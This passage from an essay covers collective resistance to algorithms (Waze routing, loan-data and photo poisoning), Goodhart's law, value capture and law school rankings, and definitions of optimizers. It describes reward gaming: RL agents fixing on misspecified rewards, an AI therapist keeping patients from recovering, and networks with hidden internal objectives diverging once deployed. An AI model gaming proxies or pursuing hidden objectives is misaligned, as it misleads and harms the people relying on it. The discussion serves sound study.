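These results come from maps and a solver, but some towns have tried similar measures. According to The Connexion, Lieusaint put traffic lights near the town entrance that operate only during the morning rush hour, when a sensor detects enough traffic. This spares residents the delay for the rest of the day. Bègles, near Bordeaux, created new one-way streets and reduced its traffic by 16 percent, or 2,700 vehicles a day.

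### Ten loans

In the second case, a bank's software learns from past loans to predict who will repay. It wrongly turns down some applicants who have little money in their accounts. If the bank regularly retrains the software, a group of volunteers could take out and repay loans resembling those applications, so that the next version would approve more such applicants.

Gürses and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 German loan records. A simple model trained on 800 of them correctly predicted the outcome of 75.5 percent of the other 200, which is modest because 70 percent of all the borrowers had repaid. Adding ten loans from the volunteers reduced wrongful refusals in the target group by nine, or by seven when other customers' new loans arrived too. But the retrained model also approved more people who would not repay. That number jumped with the seventh added loan, when the added loans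 began to change how the model weighed the purpose of a loan.

In the simulation, the volunteers have the bank's data or a good substitute. In a 2019 Phenomenal World interview, *Optimizing the Crisis*, Overdorf conceded that the plan may be unrealistic because it needs many people to take out potentially bad loans. Gürses had a deeper concern, that lenders often charge risky borrowers more instead of refusing them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, such lending led many people to lose their homes. A loan that someone can't repay harms the borrower as well as the bank, so "fewer refusals" may be the wrong objective even for the people it is supposed to help.

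Gürses and colleagues also collected 17 existing tools and practices that fit their description. Some help people avoid facial recognition or get past automated screening of job applications. Uber drivers and grocery couriers have acted together to raise their pay, and doctors have changed the codes on insurance claims to get treatment covered. AdNauseam, a browser extension by Daniel Howe and Helen Nissenbaum, aims to make advertisers' profiles of people useless, but it has no visible effect unless very many people install it.

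### What the provider does next

A provider may block a protective technology or expel the people who use it. Gürses and colleagues suggest keeping changes small enough to escape notice. They add that a provider that fights back reveals how much it depends on its power over others. This exposure is useful only if a regulator, a court or the public acts on it.

Fawkes, a program with more than 500,000 downloads, makes faint changes to people's photographs before they post them, so that facial recognition software trained on the photographs won't recognize those people later. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, showed that a company could use Fawkes to produce altered pictures and train a system that resists them. A company could also wait for a newer model, since one that appeared in March 2021 defeated the version of Fawkes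 released in July 2020. Once a company has copied a photograph, the owner can't alter that copy, so the protection has to work against every later model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that users' only hope was legislation.

The towns are in a better position because they can respond after the app does. If Waze finds a new way through Leonia, the borough can slow another street. Newer work has looked for ways to give users a similar advantage. *Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, 2026) considers an image classifier that works badly for certain groups. Users pool their queries to the classifier, train an imitation of it on the answers, and use the imitation to find a faint pattern that helps the real classifier label their pictures correctly, without the company having to retrain anything.

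In tests on a standard set of images, about 22,000 pooled queries raised accuracy on the worst-served classes to 83 percent. Users working alone could reach 98 percent, but a thousand of them needed 2.3 million queries. A defence the researchers tried weakened the correction and also made the classifier less accurate for the same disadvantaged group. Bhange and colleagues think companies have little reason to use such defences, since they presumably want correct labels too. That is plausible for photo tags but much less so for wages or loans, where corrections that benefit users may cost the company money.

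A provider may also cooperate. Leonia's police chief told the Butler Eagle that Waze had been "extremely cooperative" and had updated its app when the borough closed streets. But Waze needs to know about closed streets to give its drivers good directions, so the update doesn't show that the company would have given any weight to the residents' peace for its own sake.

### Who pays, and who chose

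Leonia went further than the simulated plan. In January 2018 it banned drivers with no business in town from its side streets at rush hour. Jacqueline Rosa, who drove through Leonia every day, complained to News 12 New Jersey that the ban forced her into New York City traffic. She and the state's transport department challenged it in court. WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018) reported that shopkeepers in Leonia itself also complained that they were losing customers.

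In August 2018 a judge declared the ban invalid because it affected a state road and lacked the department's approval, according to a New Jersey Courts document. The borough passed revised rules within weeks. It later won an appeal on the ground that the department had not investigated properly, but the two sides were still in court in 2022.

Gürses and colleagues accept that their technologies may move harm elsewhere. Their routing plan covers one town, and they expect the cars to go somewhere else. In the companion essay *Stirring the POTs*, Gürses, Overdorf and Balsa concede that some people will disagree with or suffer from whatever benefit function the designers choose. They reply that the same is true of the systems they oppose, whose users already free-ride on other people's streets. This is a fair answer to an objection from Waze, but not to one from the next town along the highway,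 which never diverted any traffic to Leonia.

Designers could at least measure who is harmed. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) estimates how people who act together to influence a music recommender affect the company, other artists and themselves. The participants' recommendations stayed as good as before. The service improved in an optimistic scenario where the campaign drew attention to emerging artists whom the software had overlooked.

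Measurement doesn't determine who should choose the objective. A borough council is elected, can hear from shopkeepers, and has to answer to a court if it exceeds its powers. An informal group of app users may have no such procedures, and several groups may want different things. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) analyses how groups of different sizes, with different strategies and goals, can influence the same classifier. Gürses and colleagues worry that when groups compete, the people with the most knowledge and money would build the most effective tools, leaving those who most need protection with the least influence.

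### More optimization as the answer to optimization

Gürses told Phenomenal World that "you can't really improve optimization systems with more optimization". Yet both worked cases use optimization to counter the effects of optimization. The first version of the proposal raised the objection that this could make matters worse. It answered that spammers and search-engine marketers have always optimized against other people's systems, and that protective technologies would make the same methods available to people with less power.

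The objection applies less to the solver than to the objective. Leonia can use a solver to find the cheapest streets to slow without claiming that the calculation justifies keeping cars out, which the council has to argue for. But in the formal model, B_pot has to express everything the protesters want. In the routing case, B_pot is 1 if the app sends no cars through the town and 0 if it sends any, so a plan that lets in ten cars scores no better than one that lets in a thousand. Gürses and colleagues admit that they struggled to express their proposal in terms of utility. They cite the economist Amartya Sen's criticism that adding up utilities ignores how welfare is distributed, and they add that such models represent collective interests and power poorly.

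They can also be used for purposes other than getting a better result from the same system. A protective technology can serve as a protest that makes an injustice visible, or as sabotage that drives users away. Even so, Gürses called the approach "a bit conservative" because it mostly takes the system's existence for granted.

For some systems, that is the main point in dispute. Bhange and colleagues improved the accuracy of software that guesses people's gender from their faces. They note that critics object to any such software, however accurate, because it treats gender as binary and visible from the outside. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) examines refusal as the alternative to correction. People stop using a system or campaign together for its owners to abandon it.

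## Proxies and the idea of a true objective

The formal model of protective technologies included a function B, the real benefit to society, which the provider could only estimate. Many writers on optimization similarly assume a *true objective*, the quantity people really want, and a *proxy*, a measured quantity used in its place. They blame bad results on the gap between the two. The health-cost algorithm fits this description, with cost as the proxy and need as the true objective. The usual name for the danger is Goodhart's law, although Charles Goodhart's original claim didn't mention a true objective.

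### From monetary targets to a general law

In the 1970s several central banks set targets for the growth of the money supply because past data showed steady relationships between money and the rest of the economy, but those relationships soon broke down. In an account that a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart recalled that the oil shock and other disturbances could partly explain this, but that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he joked that this agreed with "Goodhart's Law", that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes.

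Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that a statistical regularity may be genuine but still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. For example, if a central bank restrains one kind of deposit, banks can offer customers another kind, and the old link between deposits and spending weakens. Statisticians could measure both deposits and spending, and neither stood for something hidden.

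The psychologist Donald Campbell noticed a similar problem with social statistics independently of Goodhart and, according to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), before him. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. Campbell therefore predicted damage to schools or police forces as well as to the statistics about them.

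Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote about audits of British universities in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's claim was about two economic statistics, but this version covers any target and drops his "tend to." It also implies that there is something the measure was measuring well. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about AI agents, goes further and describes optimization as amplifying slight differences between what we say we want and what we really want.

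### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) puts the later version into mathematical form. It calls whoever is choosing the regulator. The regulator has a goal that assigns a number to every possible state of the world, but doesn't know enough to use the goal directly, so accepts only states in which some metric reaches a threshold. The link between metric and goal can then fail in four ways.

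In the *regressional* variant, selecting for a high score on the metric also selects for error. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will get tall players, but probably not the best ones. In the *extremal* variant, selection leads outside the range where the relationship between the metric and the goal held. Wind speed varies with height differently near the ground than it does higher up, so a formula that works for ordinary towers may fail for a very tall one.

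In the *causal* variant, the regulator's own action breaks the link. Someone who picks a windy valley and fills it with windmills may slow the wind. The *adversarial* variant involves other people with goals of their own. In a well-known story that may not be true, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras for the reward. Goodhart's monetary case is mainly adversarial, since banks and their customers had no reason to preserve the statistics the authorities relied on.

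### The best of a thousand

The regressional variant allows an exact calculation. Suppose an employer wants the best of 1,000 applicants. Each applicant has a true value V, and takes a test with the score

U = V + X

where X is error. V and X are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variances add up, so U has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so the top score is about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6.

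V and X contribute equally to the spread of scores, so the expected V of an applicant with score U is U/2. The top scorer has an expected V of about 2.3, and luck accounts for the other 2.3 on average.

*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) describes this effect as part of "Goodhart's curse", in which even weak optimization of a measure makes people more likely to miss their target. The employer probably misses the best applicant, whose V is about 3.2. But an applicant picked at random would have an expected V of 0, so the test is still well worth using. With a million applicants, the top score would be about 6.9 and the top scorer's expected V about 3.4. As the pool grows, the top score overstates V by more, but the expected V of the person hired also rises.

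*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to beat, because an employer who knows how large the errors tend to be can correct for them with Bayes' rule. Here the correction halves every score, so the ranking stays the same. The correction can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. If one applicant scores 4 on this test and another scores 5 on a test whose error has a variance of 3, their expected values are 4/2 = 2 and 5/4 = 1.25, so the employer should choose the applicant with the lower score.

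In this example, the expected V is always half the score, so it keeps rising as the score rises. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional variant doesn't resemble what the original law was about, and that any definition that includes it will be very broad. The steady rise in expected V also depends on the bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. If they are common enough, the top scorer will probably have a huge error and an ordinary V. Selecting harder may then be useless for the true goal, or even harmful.

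### A true reward and a misspecified one

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers often write r for the reward function that expresses what people want, and r̂ for the imperfect one that the program learns from. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines what happens when r̂ mixes up *terminal goals*, which people want for their own sake, with *instrumental goals*, which they want as a means to something else. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like the taste, or she may dislike it and care about her health. If she dislikes the taste, an assistant that assumes she likes it will cook her more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

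The main example has three states. The program earns 0 for each step in the common state, −1 in the instrumental state and a large reward M in the terminal state. At each step it can stay or try to move on. Attempts to leave the common state rarely succeed. The instrumental state leads to the terminal state, which leads straight back to the common state. The human wants the highest average reward per step.

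Suppose M is 100 and an attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in a hundred. A program that always moves on will spend about 100 steps in the common state and one in each of the others, then start again. Its average reward is 99/102, or about 0.97. Now suppose r̂ is correct except that it gives 5 for the instrumental state, perhaps because people like to see progress. Always moving on then averages 105/102 per step under r̂, or about 1.03, while staying in the instrumental state averages 5. The program that maximizes r̂ will therefore stay there forever, and its true average reward will be −1, the worst possible.

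Marklund and colleagues proved that even a slight mixing of means and ends has this result if M is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. They also showed how the mixing can arise. Developers often learn r̂ by asking people to choose between short clips of behaviour, assuming that people compare only the rewards within the clips. If people also consider where each clip is leading, the method can assign a high reward to a position that only makes later reward likely.

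Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross a ladder to reach a key. A program that other researchers had trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. But the proof covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work.

### What the picture presupposes

The employer's V and the human's r are part of the set-up, so nobody has to find out what they are. Outside such examples, the claim that a proxy has departed from a true objective presupposes that the objective:

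1. exists apart from the measuring;
2. is determinate, so that there is a fact about how well each outcome meets it;
3. fits on one scale;
4. belongs to an identifiable person or group;
5. stays fixed while people pursue the proxy.

All of this holds for a noisy wind sensor. Air moves past the mast whether or not anyone measures it. Once an engineer has specified a place and a period, there is a fact about the average speed, and it can be expressed on a single scale, metres per second. The engineer who needs the figure decides what the sensor is for. If the sensor reads low in storms, a better instrument will reveal the error. Windmills may slow the wind, but they don't change what counts as wind speed.

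A good education is a harder case. Pupils learn things that no exam records, so education certainly includes more than the scores. But suppose one school's pupils are better at mathematics and another's read more for pleasure. There may be no common scale for comparing the two, and no fact about which school gives the better education. Pupils, parents, employers and governments also want different things from schools, and none of them obviously has the right to decide what the true objective is.

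The objective doesn't stay fixed either. Someone who learns to love music at school may judge their schooling by a standard they didn't have when it began. People may also adopt the measure itself as their aim, which philosophers call value capture. Changing objectives complicate Alice's case too, because someone who starts eating vegetables for her health may come to enjoy them.

Despite these doubts, we can recognize some failures. If a teacher secretly raises every grade, nobody has learned anything more, and by any serious account of education this is no improvement. We can know that one outcome is no better than another without a complete ranking. But we need to know much more to say how far exam scores have drifted from a good education, or which school policy is best.

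### Whose goal has the proxy failed?

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain all such failures with one mechanism, in which a regulator has a goal and rewards or selects *agents* according to a proxy for it. In Hanoi in 1902, French officials wanted fewer rats and paid residents a cent for each tail. People soon saw live rats without tails, and some residents bred rats for the money.

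On this account, a proxy comes under pressure to fail when it has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy without serving the goal. The pressure doesn't always lead to failure, because other forces may keep the proxy aligned with the goal. Failure also doesn't require anyone to cheat. John and colleagues apply the account to peahens, which choose mates by their tails, and to the brain, where dopamine serves as a proxy for the value of an action and addictive drugs raise dopamine directly. In such cases they speak "as if" the system had a goal, because this is a convenient way to explain its behavior.

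Several commentators objected to this use of "goal" in replies published with the article. The biologist Peter Nonacs argued that a peacock's showy tail is a good proxy for a peahen because her true goal is to have the most grandchildren, and showy sons attract many mates. The tail seems a bad proxy if her goal is healthy chicks, because it can make a peacock less healthy. Tuomas Pernu asked whose desires count, since an addict's drug use is a failure for the person even though the dopamine system is working as it should. Jonathan Bartlett warned that researchers without a method for identifying purposes may invent them. He suggested counting a process as goal-directed if it uses the system's energy and helps to maintain the system. This test suits organisms better than schools.

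The psychologist José-Miguel Fernández-Dols thought that in many human cases the problem is the goal itself. He accepted the idea of proxy failure for things people can check, such as whether a patient has died. But he argued that no concrete measure can capture justice or liberty, and that a proxy for such a goal "succeeds" only as long as a society is willing to keep up the illusion of achieving it.

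In their response, John and colleagues denied that a system has a single correct goal. Whether a proxy fails or succeeds depends on the choice of regulator, goal and agent. They told Fernández-Dols that an ideal can be worth approaching even if it can't be reached, although people should abandon some goals, such as recreating France in colonial Vietnam.

This answer is reasonable, but it gives up the idea that one objective is the true one. John and colleagues concede that one can always find a goal for which a proxy has not failed. At the very least, every proxy is a perfect measure of itself, just as every decision is optimal for some objective. Someone who says that a proxy has failed therefore needs to say what the goal is and whose it is.

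### The true objective as an idealization

A defender of the true objective can say that it is useful in the same way as the frictionless surfaces in physicists' calculations, which don't exist either. John and colleagues give one reason to expect that a goal can be expressed as a single number. Anyone who chooses consistently between every pair of options has in effect ranked them all, and numbers can represent the ranking. They admit that not every goal allows this. They also prefer to treat proxies as single numbers because researchers in many fields can then use the same mathematics of optimization.

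The idealization works best when the conclusion would be the same for any plausible objective. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on a reward that includes small signs of progress. A cured patient stops coming, while a patient who keeps resisting a compulsion for one minute earns it the same small reward at every session. The therapist might therefore never ask the patient to resist for longer. We don't need to know a patient's exact reward function to see that this is bad, because almost everyone who seeks such treatment wants to get better.

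Suppose a school drops music to make time for mathematics, and its exam scores rise. Some parents will think the pupils' education has improved, and others that it has got worse. A critic who says the scores have departed from the true objective is taking a side in that disagreement while appearing to report a measurement error.

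## What measuring does to the thing measured

Exam scores can change what parents and teachers want from a school. Sociologists call this *reactivity*, a change in people or institutions caused by measuring them. Research on how societies use numbers gives reasons to doubt an assumption behind the idea of a true objective, that what people want stays fixed while they pursue a proxy.

### Turning qualities into quantities

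*Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines commensuration as comparing different entities by a common metric. A cost-benefit analysis of a dam, for example, values electricity, irrigation and flooded farmland in dollars. This turns differences of kind into differences of amount, so officials can trade one thing for another. Espeland and Stevens analyse this as a form of power, because whoever picks the metric decides which differences matter. People who say that something can't be measured this way are contesting that decision.

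The Bureau of Reclamation, the American agency that builds dams in the West, spent more than four decades planning the Orme Dam, where the Salt and Verde rivers meet in Arizona. As Espeland recounts in *Legally Mediated Identity*, the dam would have flooded most of the small reservation where a Yavapai community had lived since 1903, on a fragment of its ancestral land. For years, the Yavapai said the land was not for sale. Younger officials, who believed in rational-choice methods, took this refusal as bargaining for a higher price.

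Their mistake is understandable, because someone who refuses every offer behaves like someone with a very high price. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that these two people differ. In his view, refusing to put a price on a friend is part of friendship, so a person who names a price shows that they are not much of a friend. Other philosophers reply that people can judge friendship to be worth far more than money without being willing to sell it. That may be right, but the officials were still mistaken, because compensation is an exchange and the Yavapai were refusing to make one.

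The government never built the dam. Chicago Reference's *The Struggle for Water*, a description of Espeland's book on the dispute, adds that the struggle changed the values of all three groups: the Yavapai, the younger officials and the older engineers who had championed the dam. The Yavapai gained a stronger sense of their own history. An analyst who had surveyed their values at the start, to get the objective function right, would have recorded values that the planning process then changed.

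### Conventions and distrust

The French statistician Alain Desrosières, author of *The Politics of Large Numbers*, held that quantifying means first agreeing on conventions and then measuring. For example, people are unemployed under the international definition if they have no work, are available for it and are looking for it. Someone who did one hour of paid work in the survey week counts as employed, and someone who has given up looking counts as neither employed nor unemployed. Statisticians can apply these rules well or badly, but no count could show that one hour was the right limit.

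The category of unemployment is a statistical convention, but governments design benefits around it, unions argue over the total, and people come to describe themselves as unemployed. The convention becomes part of the world that later statisticians measure, which is why Desrosières did not conclude that unemployment figures are fictions.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that experts tie themselves to numerical rules mostly when outsiders distrust their judgement. An official who follows a strict rule can tell critics that anyone else would have got the same answer. The state engineers of nineteenth-century France, who had trained at elite schools and held a secure position, calculated a great deal but kept the freedom to overrule a calculation. The US Army Corps of Engineers, by contrast, had to defend its dams and levees before Congress against railways,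 power companies and rival agencies. A 1936 law required the benefits of flood-control projects to exceed their costs, and decades of disputes then pushed the agencies towards uniform ways of calculating both.

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) illustrates a drawback of this protection with an example from Porter. English landholders once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, whereas an acre is the same size everywhere. A king who gave each soldier a hide gave them all a similar living, but ten acres each might make some rich and leave others hungry. However, only local people could say how big a hide was, while a clerk in the capital could check acres. Centralized governments therefore moved to the acre, which was easier to administer but less closely connected to what the soldiers needed.

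### What the rankings did to law schools

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* first ranked American law schools in 1987 and has ranked them every year since 1990. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied the consequences in an article, *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), and a book, *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), drawing on online discussions among applicants and more than 200 interviews with deans, other administrators and students. Their *Rating the Rankings* (2009) describes schools responding to each year's list with anything from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings and fear of dismissal. Most educators disliked the magazine's methods, but they couldn't ignore the effect of a lower rank on applicants, alumni and employers.

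They identified two main mechanisms. One is the *self-fulfilling prophecy*, in which a belief makes itself true. Many schools had almost the same overall score, but the list still ranked them. Applicants treated the gaps as real, so higher-ranked schools attracted stronger students, and by the next year the gaps were real. The magazine's opinion surveys worked in a similar way. Answers from academics, lawyers and judges made up 40 percent of a school's score, but few respondents could know much about most of the schools, so many relied on reputations that earlier rankings had helped to form.

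The other mechanism is commensuration, which means putting different things on a single scale. Some schools trained corporate lawyers, some trained scholars, and some trained people to serve poor communities nearby, but the ranking scored them all on the same scale. A dean who had thought of another school as different now saw it as a few places higher or lower, and the dean's own school could fall in the ranking without getting any worse.

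The formula's details then shaped everyday decisions. The magazine used the *median* admission test score of each entering class, the score of the student in the middle. If a class of five has scores of 150, 155, 160, 165 and 170, the median is 160. Replacing the student who scored 155 with one who scored 162 raises the median to 162. Replacing the student who scored 150 with one who scored 159 raises the average by more but leaves the median at 160. A school that wants to climb the rankings should therefore spend its scholarship money on applicants just above its current median.

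Espeland and Sauder found law schools doing much the same. They moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high scores, and they spent more on brochures for the people who filled in the surveys. Careers staff tracked down graduates to record their jobs when they could have been advising students. Some schools steered applicants with weaker scores into part-time programmes, because the magazine counted only full-time students. The magazine and the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, later tightened the rules on job figures so that work in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as work in a law firm. Sauder did not expect this to end the problem, which he called "a continual game" in an interview that GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) reproduces.

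Interviews are good evidence of how administrators explained their decisions, but weaker evidence of what they would have done without a ranking. Tuition was rising over the same years, and competition for students might have changed scholarships anyway. A comparison with business schools strengthens the case that the ranking influenced these decisions. Several publications rank business schools by different methods, and Espeland and Sauder found that this gave any single list less influence, since a dean whose school did badly in one could point to another.

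### The schools walk out

In November 2022 Yale Law School, which had been first in every edition of the annual ranking, announced that it would stop giving the magazine data. Harvard followed the same day, and more than 40 schools eventually joined them. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, objected that the formula penalized schools for helping students into public-interest work and for giving need-based aid. For example, graduates on Yale-funded fellowships had counted for little in the employment figures.

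The magazine kept ranking all the schools, using figures that the American Bar Association requires them to publish. It also changed its formula for the 2023 edition, cutting the weight of opinion surveys from 40 to 25 percent and raising the weight of employment ten months after graduation from 14 to 33 percent. School-funded fellowships now counted in full if they were long-term and full-time. Test scores and college grades counted for less than half as much as before. Yale tied with Stanford for first place.

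The walkout changed the metric, but the schools are still ranked by it. Deans now have less reason to buy high test scores and more reason to make sure every graduate has a job that counts in the ranking. The list also changed when the magazine adopted new weights, although no school became better or worse that day. Someone who takes the old ranking as a proxy for law school quality, and the new one as a better proxy, needs some independent idea of that quality. But by 2023 the ranking had been around for most deans' entire careers and nearly all applicants' entire lives.

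### When the score becomes the aim

A law school dean can chase a rank while privately despising it, but the philosopher Nguyen is more interested in people who stop despising it. Value capture, as Nguyen defines it, has three conditions: a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming; their surroundings present them with an explicit, usually simplified version of some value, such as a score; and that version, unaltered, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life. Nguyen describes a couple on a long European holiday who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners with a friend because they hadn't reached the step counts on their fitness trackers.

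People can use a metric without being captured by it if they judge its usefulness by something else they care about. Someone who wants to feel healthier may aim for a daily step count, check after a few months whether it has helped, and drop it if it hasn't. An applicant who wants to reform immigration law may check school rankings because a prestigious school brings influence, but still choose a lower-ranked school that trains activists better.

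Capture can be hard to detect by asking people what they value. In what Nguyen calls *application capture*, people keep the same stated goal but use a metric to judge whether they have reached it. A scholar might still sincerely describe the goal as truth or understanding, but judge each finished article by its citations and plan the next one accordingly.

How often this happens is an empirical question, but it is hard to study when rewards are involved. Nguyen accepts that law schools may only have been responding to incentives, but relies on Espeland and Sauder's finding that most students seemed to care about rank directly. The online discussions are imperfect evidence, since applicants who post about rankings probably care about them more than others do. The UN's Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, is a clearer case because no money depended on it. Its makers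 also warned loudly that it was a gross simplification. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who reports that governments became intensely concerned with their position anyway, though they may still have wanted prestige, which is a kind of reward.

Nguyen's argument that capture does harm draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram's idea that people try out a goal, notice whether life under it is absorbing or dull, and adjust. When Nguyen took up rock climbing and tried to advance up the standard difficulty scale, he was miserable. The sport became a joy when he looked for elegant climbs and tried to do them with control. A captured climber would have kept trying to advance up the scale. A better scale wouldn't solve this, because an institution needs a measure that strangers can apply the same way everywhere, and such a measure can't also fit each climber.

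Having a say in the metric helps only to a degree. Nguyen tells a slightly fictionalized story about humanities departments that agreed on targets to propose to their university, including 5 percent more posts. Members also cared about creative work, but they had no way to track creativity over the years, so it never became a target. The departments chose the targets themselves, and creativity was still left out because many people had to coordinate.

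Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) extends the argument by asking why people enjoy scores in games. According to Publishers Weekly's review, the answer is that a game's scoring rules give players room to solve problems creatively, while institutional scores make policies rigid and distort values. 99% Invisible's account recounts Nguyen's own capture by the rankings of philosophy journals, which led to work so boring that Nguyen almost left the profession. Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, quotes the book on whether people can stop playing someone else's game: "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here."

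### Is there an objective that measuring leaves alone?

Goodhart's law, as most people now use it, describes a proxy that drifts away from a fixed goal. In the law school case, the goal may have changed as well. Suppose an applicant in 1985 wanted a school with a strong legal aid clinic, and a similar applicant in 2015 wanted the highest-ranked school that would admit them. The ranking matches what the second applicant wants almost perfectly, partly because it helped to produce that preference. A critic who measures the gap between the ranking and what applicants want will find that it has shrunk and might call this an improvement.

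Defenders of the proxy picture can answer that reactivity can be modeled too. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues did this in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A developer normally trains a model on data from a fixed source. Here the source depends on the model, so the developer has to care about the model's error on the data it brings about. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on people's reactions would leave it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the error function is well behaved and people react only mildly to changes in the model.

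Suppose a magazine publishes a forecast θ of a school's reputation, on a scale of 0 to 100. People who ignored the forecast would rate the school at 80, but in fact they go halfway towards the published figure, so the reputation they report is

y = (80 + θ)/2

If the magazine publishes 60, people report 70. If it publishes 70 the next year, they report 75, then 77.5 the year after, and the figures approach 80, which is the opinion people would have held without the magazine. But if people repeat what they read, then y = θ, and a forecast of 60 comes true as reliably as a forecast of 80. Accuracy is then no evidence about the school, and a magazine that wants only to be accurate benefits from making people depend on it.

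The mathematics therefore handles reactivity well as long as some part of people's judgement stays independent. It also takes the error function as given. A modeller can predict that applicants will come to care about rank, but even an accurate prediction doesn't determine whether that change leaves them better off.

Another reply is that some aims survive measurement. Before anyone recorded vaccination rates, people wanted children not to die of measles, and they still do. Nguyen agrees that vaccination and carbon emissions are worth pursuing through clear, shared targets, even if some nuance is lost, but sees little to gain from everyone sharing one standard of fitness or musical taste. The 2022 walkout suggests that aims can survive in law schools too, since Gerken appealed to public service and financial need after three decades of rankings. But Yale had the least to fear from leaving,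 so its example is weak evidence of what deans at lower-ranked schools still wanted or could safely want.

The hardest objection for critics of metrics to answer is that they need a standard of their own. If the rankings changed what everyone wants from a law school, and no standard exists apart from those wants, nobody can say that the rankings did harm. Nguyen appeals to such a standard, how well a person's life goes, and treats boredom and engagement as signs of it. These signs can fail because, as Nguyen acknowledges, a captured person may be energetic, motivated and wholly devoted to the score.

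But a standard can be outside the metric even if institutions have influenced it. When scholarships went to applicants with higher scores, some students could no longer afford law school. They were worse off by the standards of 1985 and by those of today. It is much harder to tell whether applicants who now care mostly about rank have lost something. They could try Millgram's method and live for a while by another aim, but someone who has already chosen a law school by its rank, and borrowed heavily to attend it, can't easily do that.

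## What makes something an optimizer

Editors chose the formula for the law school rankings, and deans responded to it. In such cases we know who is optimizing, whatever we think of the objective. The meaning is much less clear when someone calls a neural network or a plant an optimizer. Alignment researchers have defined the word in several ways that classify even familiar objects differently.

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan wanted a definition that would let people check a program's code for optimization before running it. The worry behind this was that a developer might train a network to earn a high reward without knowing that it picks its actions by searching for those that score well on some other measure. That measure may have correlated with the reward so far, but the two may diverge once the network is in use, and the network may then cause unwelcome outcomes.

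### The bottle cap and the liver

On one simple definition, a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. A bottle cap passes this test for the amount of water in the bottle, because without the cap the water would evaporate or spill. But the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed. Filan's other example, the liver, is harder to dismiss because it is so complicated. If Filan's liver stopped working, Filan would die and earn no more money, and hardly any change to the liver would make Filan much richer. The test therefore implies that the liver is optimizing Filan's bank balance, which seems wrong.

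The test can also exclude real optimizers, as Filan later argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. The counterexamples are modeled on Frankfurt cases from the philosophy of moral responsibility, in which someone chooses to do something that a hidden backup would have made them do anyway. Suppose a robot plans how to pack a warehouse, and a second robot would take over and do equally well if the first broke down. The first robot does all the planning, but removing it would make no difference to the packing.

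### A search inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, avoids both problems by defining optimizers by their mechanism rather than their results. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective function that is "explicitly represented within the system". Route planners and the programs that train neural networks meet this definition, but bottle caps do not, and networks that label images generally do not either, however accurate they are.

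This definition presupposes that the system has parts that play these roles. The objective is the system's own scoring rule, so an observer doesn't have to supply one, but someone still has to identify it. Interviewing Hubinger on the podcast AXRP in 2021, Filan described a badly written maze-solving program. Its variable "my_utility" stood for the length of the path, but its function "my_maximizer" found the minimum, so the program took the shortest path. Hubinger answered that the real objective was the negative of the one the names suggested. A neural network's parameters don't come with names that suggest an objective.

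Hubinger and colleagues distinguish this internal objective from a *behavioural objective*, which is the objective a system's behaviour appears to serve. Arguably even a brick has a behavioural objective, since we can choose a scoring rule to fit whatever it does, as we can for any decision.

Knowing that a system contains a search helps us predict what it will do in new situations. A route planner with an accurate map of a city will find fast routes there, even if nobody has tested it on those streets. If the map is wrong, the planner will still return the route that scores best on the map, which may lead the driver to a bridge that doesn't exist.

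### Movement towards a target

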